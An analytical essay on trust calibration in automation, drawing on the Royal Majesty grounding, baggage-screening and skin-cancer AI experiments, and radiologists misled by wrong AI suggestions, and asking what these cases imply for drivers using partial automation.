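The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot treated these estimates as GPS positions, so it stopped correcting for wind and current, which pushed the ship west at an average of about half a knot. Nobody aboard noticed for more than 33 hours. At 22:25 on 10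 June, the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles off course, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers read their position from the GPS every hour and plotted it on a chart. The receiver also showed two short codes, "SOL" and "DR", which meant that it had lost the satellite signal. All the watch officers knew these codes but testified that they hadn't seen them. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) note in *On Your Watch* that the codes were about one-sixth the size of the position figures. The receiver had also sounded an alarm, but it lasted only a second and came during a busy departure.

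The NTSB thinks the officers probably also didn't know about a limit of the autopilot's alarm. The autopilot did its own dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the result differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. This could catch erratic GPS positions, but it could not detect that the GPS was itself using dead reckoning, because both calculations used the same speed and heading and gave the same answer.

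The officers had learned from experience to rely on the alarm. In earlier months the GPS had sometimes lost its signal for a few minutes, which made the map on the radar screen jump about and usually set off the alarm. They had good reason to expect an alarm whenever the GPS failed, but they had seen only one kind of failure. Similarly, a driver who has watched ACC stop behind other cars in many queues has good reason to rely on it, but has seen it handle only one kind of situation.

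On the last evening, the officers relied on the GPS to interpret what they saw. The chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and assumed it was that one. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles away. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy. He also did nothing when lookouts reported red lights that ships in the traffic lanes don't normally see and, minutes before the grounding, blue and white water dead ahead.

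A second receiver, which used radio stations on land, showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because the GPS error had probably passed ten miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

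The NTSB blamed overreliance on the automation, poor training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. Lützhöft and Dekker object that these signs look like warnings only to someone who knows how the voyage ended. Their objection is reasonable for the missing buoy, which could have had an innocent explanation, but weaker for the blue and white water, since the ship was supposed to be in a deep-water lane.

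According to both accounts, the officers believed the GPS and relied on an alarm that could not detect this fault. The case therefore links a false belief to a late response more clearly than the BlueCruise crashes do, although the testimony came after the accident. But over-trust was not the only cause, since the officers had also left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of zero. At its usual setting of three metres, it might have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

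### Screening baggage

A single accident can't show whether people's trust usually follows a system's reliability. *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) tested this with 225 participants. They searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with help from an automated aid whose reliability varied.

People who expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to changes in the aid's reliability, both upward and downward, than people with lower expectations. Pop (2013), in a thesis of the same title with 176 participants, traced the difference to what people blamed for the aid's errors. Those with high expectations tended to blame the situation rather than the aid. In the experiment with 225 people, the difference disappeared when the researchers manipulated what participants saw as the cause of the errors.

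This makes sense if blaming an aid's errors on the situation helps people learn where it fails. People who think the aid struggles with cluttered bags can trust it less on those and more on others. They would have no reason to distinguish between bags if they thought the aid was bad in general. Khastgir and colleagues made a similar argument about explaining why a car's camera fails in fog.

But greater sensitivity does not necessarily mean better calibration, and people who blame the situation can miss a real fault. The second officer on the Royal Majesty suspected the radar when the GPS was wrong.

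Madhavan, in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, measured reliance as well as trust. Forty students looked for knives in 400 X-ray images, a fifth of which contained one. After each image they saw the aid's verdict, gave their own and learned whether they were right. The aid was 70% reliable for half of the images and 90% reliable for the other half. Some students had been told how the aid worked and that it was new and unproven. These students trusted it more than those who had been told nothing about it. When the aid was 70% reliable and reported no knife, they agreed 74% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

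The extra agreement was probably an improvement. If the 70% aid is equally accurate for bags with and without knives, then out of 100 bags, it correctly clears 56 of the 80 without a knife and wrongly clears 6 of the 20 with one. Its "no knife" reports are then right 56 times out of 62, or about 90% of the time, while its "knife" reports are right only 14 times out of 38, or about 37%. Students who rejected over a third of the "no knife" reports probably rejected a lot of good advice, though some caution is sensible if missing a knife is worse than searching a bag needlessly.

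The calculation also shows that people can have good reason to trust an aid when it gives one answer but doubt it when it gives the other. Researchers can work this out because they know how many bags contain knives and how often the aid is wrong.

### Showing people an AI model's limitations

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested whether telling people about an AI model's limitations improves their trust in it. In October 2025, 418 UK adults each assessed 15 predictions by a model that looks for skin cancer in photographs. For each photograph, they saw the model's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction.

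Participants first received one of five introductions. One contained no example predictions. Three contained two examples each: both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The fifth, the limitations version, also contained one of each, and showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the prediction.

Participants rated each prediction from 0 to 100 for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy, and completed a general trust questionnaire at the end. The table gives the estimated averages, with both measures on a 0 to 100 scale. The middle column combines the trust and trustworthiness ratings.

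| Introduction | Trust in individual predictions | General trust in the system |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| Two confident examples | 69.8 | 72.1 |
| Two unconfident examples | 71.3 | 73.9 |
| One of each | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| One of each, plus limitations | 73.1 | 75.2 |

People who saw the limitations trusted individual predictions about six points more than people who saw no examples. This difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for factors such as participants' general tendency to trust AI, but the difference in general trust did not.

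The group with no examples had missed more than the limitations, so this result doesn't show that learning about limitations raised trust. The fairest comparison is with people who saw one example of each kind, because only the demonstration of the model's weakness differed. Trust in individual predictions differed by two points between these groups, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.42), and general trust was almost the same. The demonstration may therefore have had no effect on trust, although a check suggested that participants had understood its message.

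The researchers measured calibration as the distance between participants' ratings and the model's performance. The difference between the limitations group and the group with no examples was significant under some measures of performance but not others. For trust in individual predictions, it was significant under three of six measures.

The study also divided participants among five sets of cases, on which the model performed differently. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust in predictions was, while the introduction added about 3%. This doesn't show that people noticed how good the predictions were, although the researchers conclude that they did. Suppose the model is right in 60% of one set and 90% of another, and everyone rates their trust in every prediction at 70. Ratings are then 10 points too high for the first set and 20 too low for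 the second, so the set explains all the variation in calibration even though nobody noticed a difference. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the study's trust ratings themselves.

The researchers found no sign that trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from.

In the experiment, participants' trust was slightly higher with examples than without them. Participants never had to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the experiment did not measure whether the examples changed their reliance.

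Surveys that ask people to judge their own calibration have a bigger problem, because people who trust a system too much would probably also say that their trust is well calibrated. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who trusted their AI system more were also more likely to think that their trust matched its performance. Rehman acknowledges that the survey can't show whether anyone's trust was actually calibrated.

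### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medical experiments come closer to measuring appropriate reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using standard categories. They were shown suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

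| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the radiologists had ignored the suggestions, the two columns should have been about equal, provided that the mammograms were equally difficult. The large gaps therefore show that wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. But the groups were small, and the researchers had invented the suggestions, so the figures don't show how often a real product would mislead its users.

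Experiments should also measure the benefits of relying on a system. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, who were much more likely to make an accurate decision with correct AI support but were less accurate with incorrect support than with none. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

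### Advice and delegation

Benk and Sokol regard acting on an AI recommendation as a form of delegation. But someone using a decision aid delegates one decision at a time, while a driver using automation delegates steering and speed continuously.

When people decide separately whether to accept each suggestion, researchers can measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Suppose an aid gives 28 correct suggestions and 12 wrong ones, and two people each accept 33 of the 40. The first accepts 25 correct suggestions and 8 wrong ones, so she accepts 67% of the wrong suggestions (over-reliance) and rejects 11% of the correct ones (under-reliance). The second accepts all 28 correct suggestions and only 5 wrong ones, which is better on both measures. Because their overall acceptance rates are the same, researchers can see this difference only if they know which suggestions were correct.

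Drivers rely on partial automation by not intervening. Researchers can't easily count how often a driver accepts the car's decisions, because she makes no separate choice each time the car steers or holds its speed. Braking before ACC would have isn't comparable to rejecting good advice, since a Level 2 driver should not wait to see whether the car will respond.

| | Radiologist using suggestions | Officer using an autopilot | Driver using partial automation |
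|---|---|---|---|
| If the person does nothing | The case remains undecided | The ship stays on the autopilot's course | The car continues under automation |
| Time to correct an error | Usually until the diagnosis is final | Often hours | Sometimes seconds |
| Errors studied per person | 12 in Dratsch's experiment | One on the Royal Majesty | Often one |

The Royal Majesty is the most similar of these cases to driving because its officers also continuously delegated work to automation. They had far more time to respond than any driver does, but extra time helps only if someone suspects a problem.

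### What carries over to driving

The finding most likely to apply to drivers is that a good record can lead people to accept a system's failures. The Royal Majesty's officers had years of mostly reliable GPS, the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, and the drivers on the Swedish test track had half an hour of nearly faultless automation. Their tasks and time with the system differed widely, so the effect probably doesn't depend on the details of driving.

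Madhavan's experiment also supports the earlier finding that information about a system can raise trust, even when that information includes a warning. But the skin-cancer study gives reason to doubt that the warning itself raises trust. People may trust a system more just because they have learned something about it or seen it work.

The size of these effects doesn't transfer to driving. A radiologist who saw 12 wrong suggestions in 40 cases had many chances to become suspicious, while a driver may go years without encountering a particular system limit. Similarly, a 70% reliable aid in the baggage experiments makes about 60 mistakes in 200 images, so the fact that people's trust follows its reliability doesn't show that drivers would notice a rare failure.

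Experience also probably wouldn't protect drivers as it partly protected the radiologists. An experienced radiologist can spot a wrong suggestion by reading the mammogram herself. Almost any driver can recognise a stopped vehicle, but she can't tell from that whether the car will brake for it.

Some ways of reducing over-trust in decision aids won't work in a car. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide for themselves before seeing it. A car adjusts its speed too often to ask the driver for a decision each time.

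Independent checks are more promising. After the Royal Majesty grounding, the NTSB recommended that ships' navigation systems compare several position receivers and alert the crew when they disagree. A car can similarly compare its radar and camera, though it would still need a way to choose between them when they conflict. The check also has to be independent. A driver who counts on emergency braking as a backup for ACC may be making the same mistake as the ship's officers if both systems use the same sensors.
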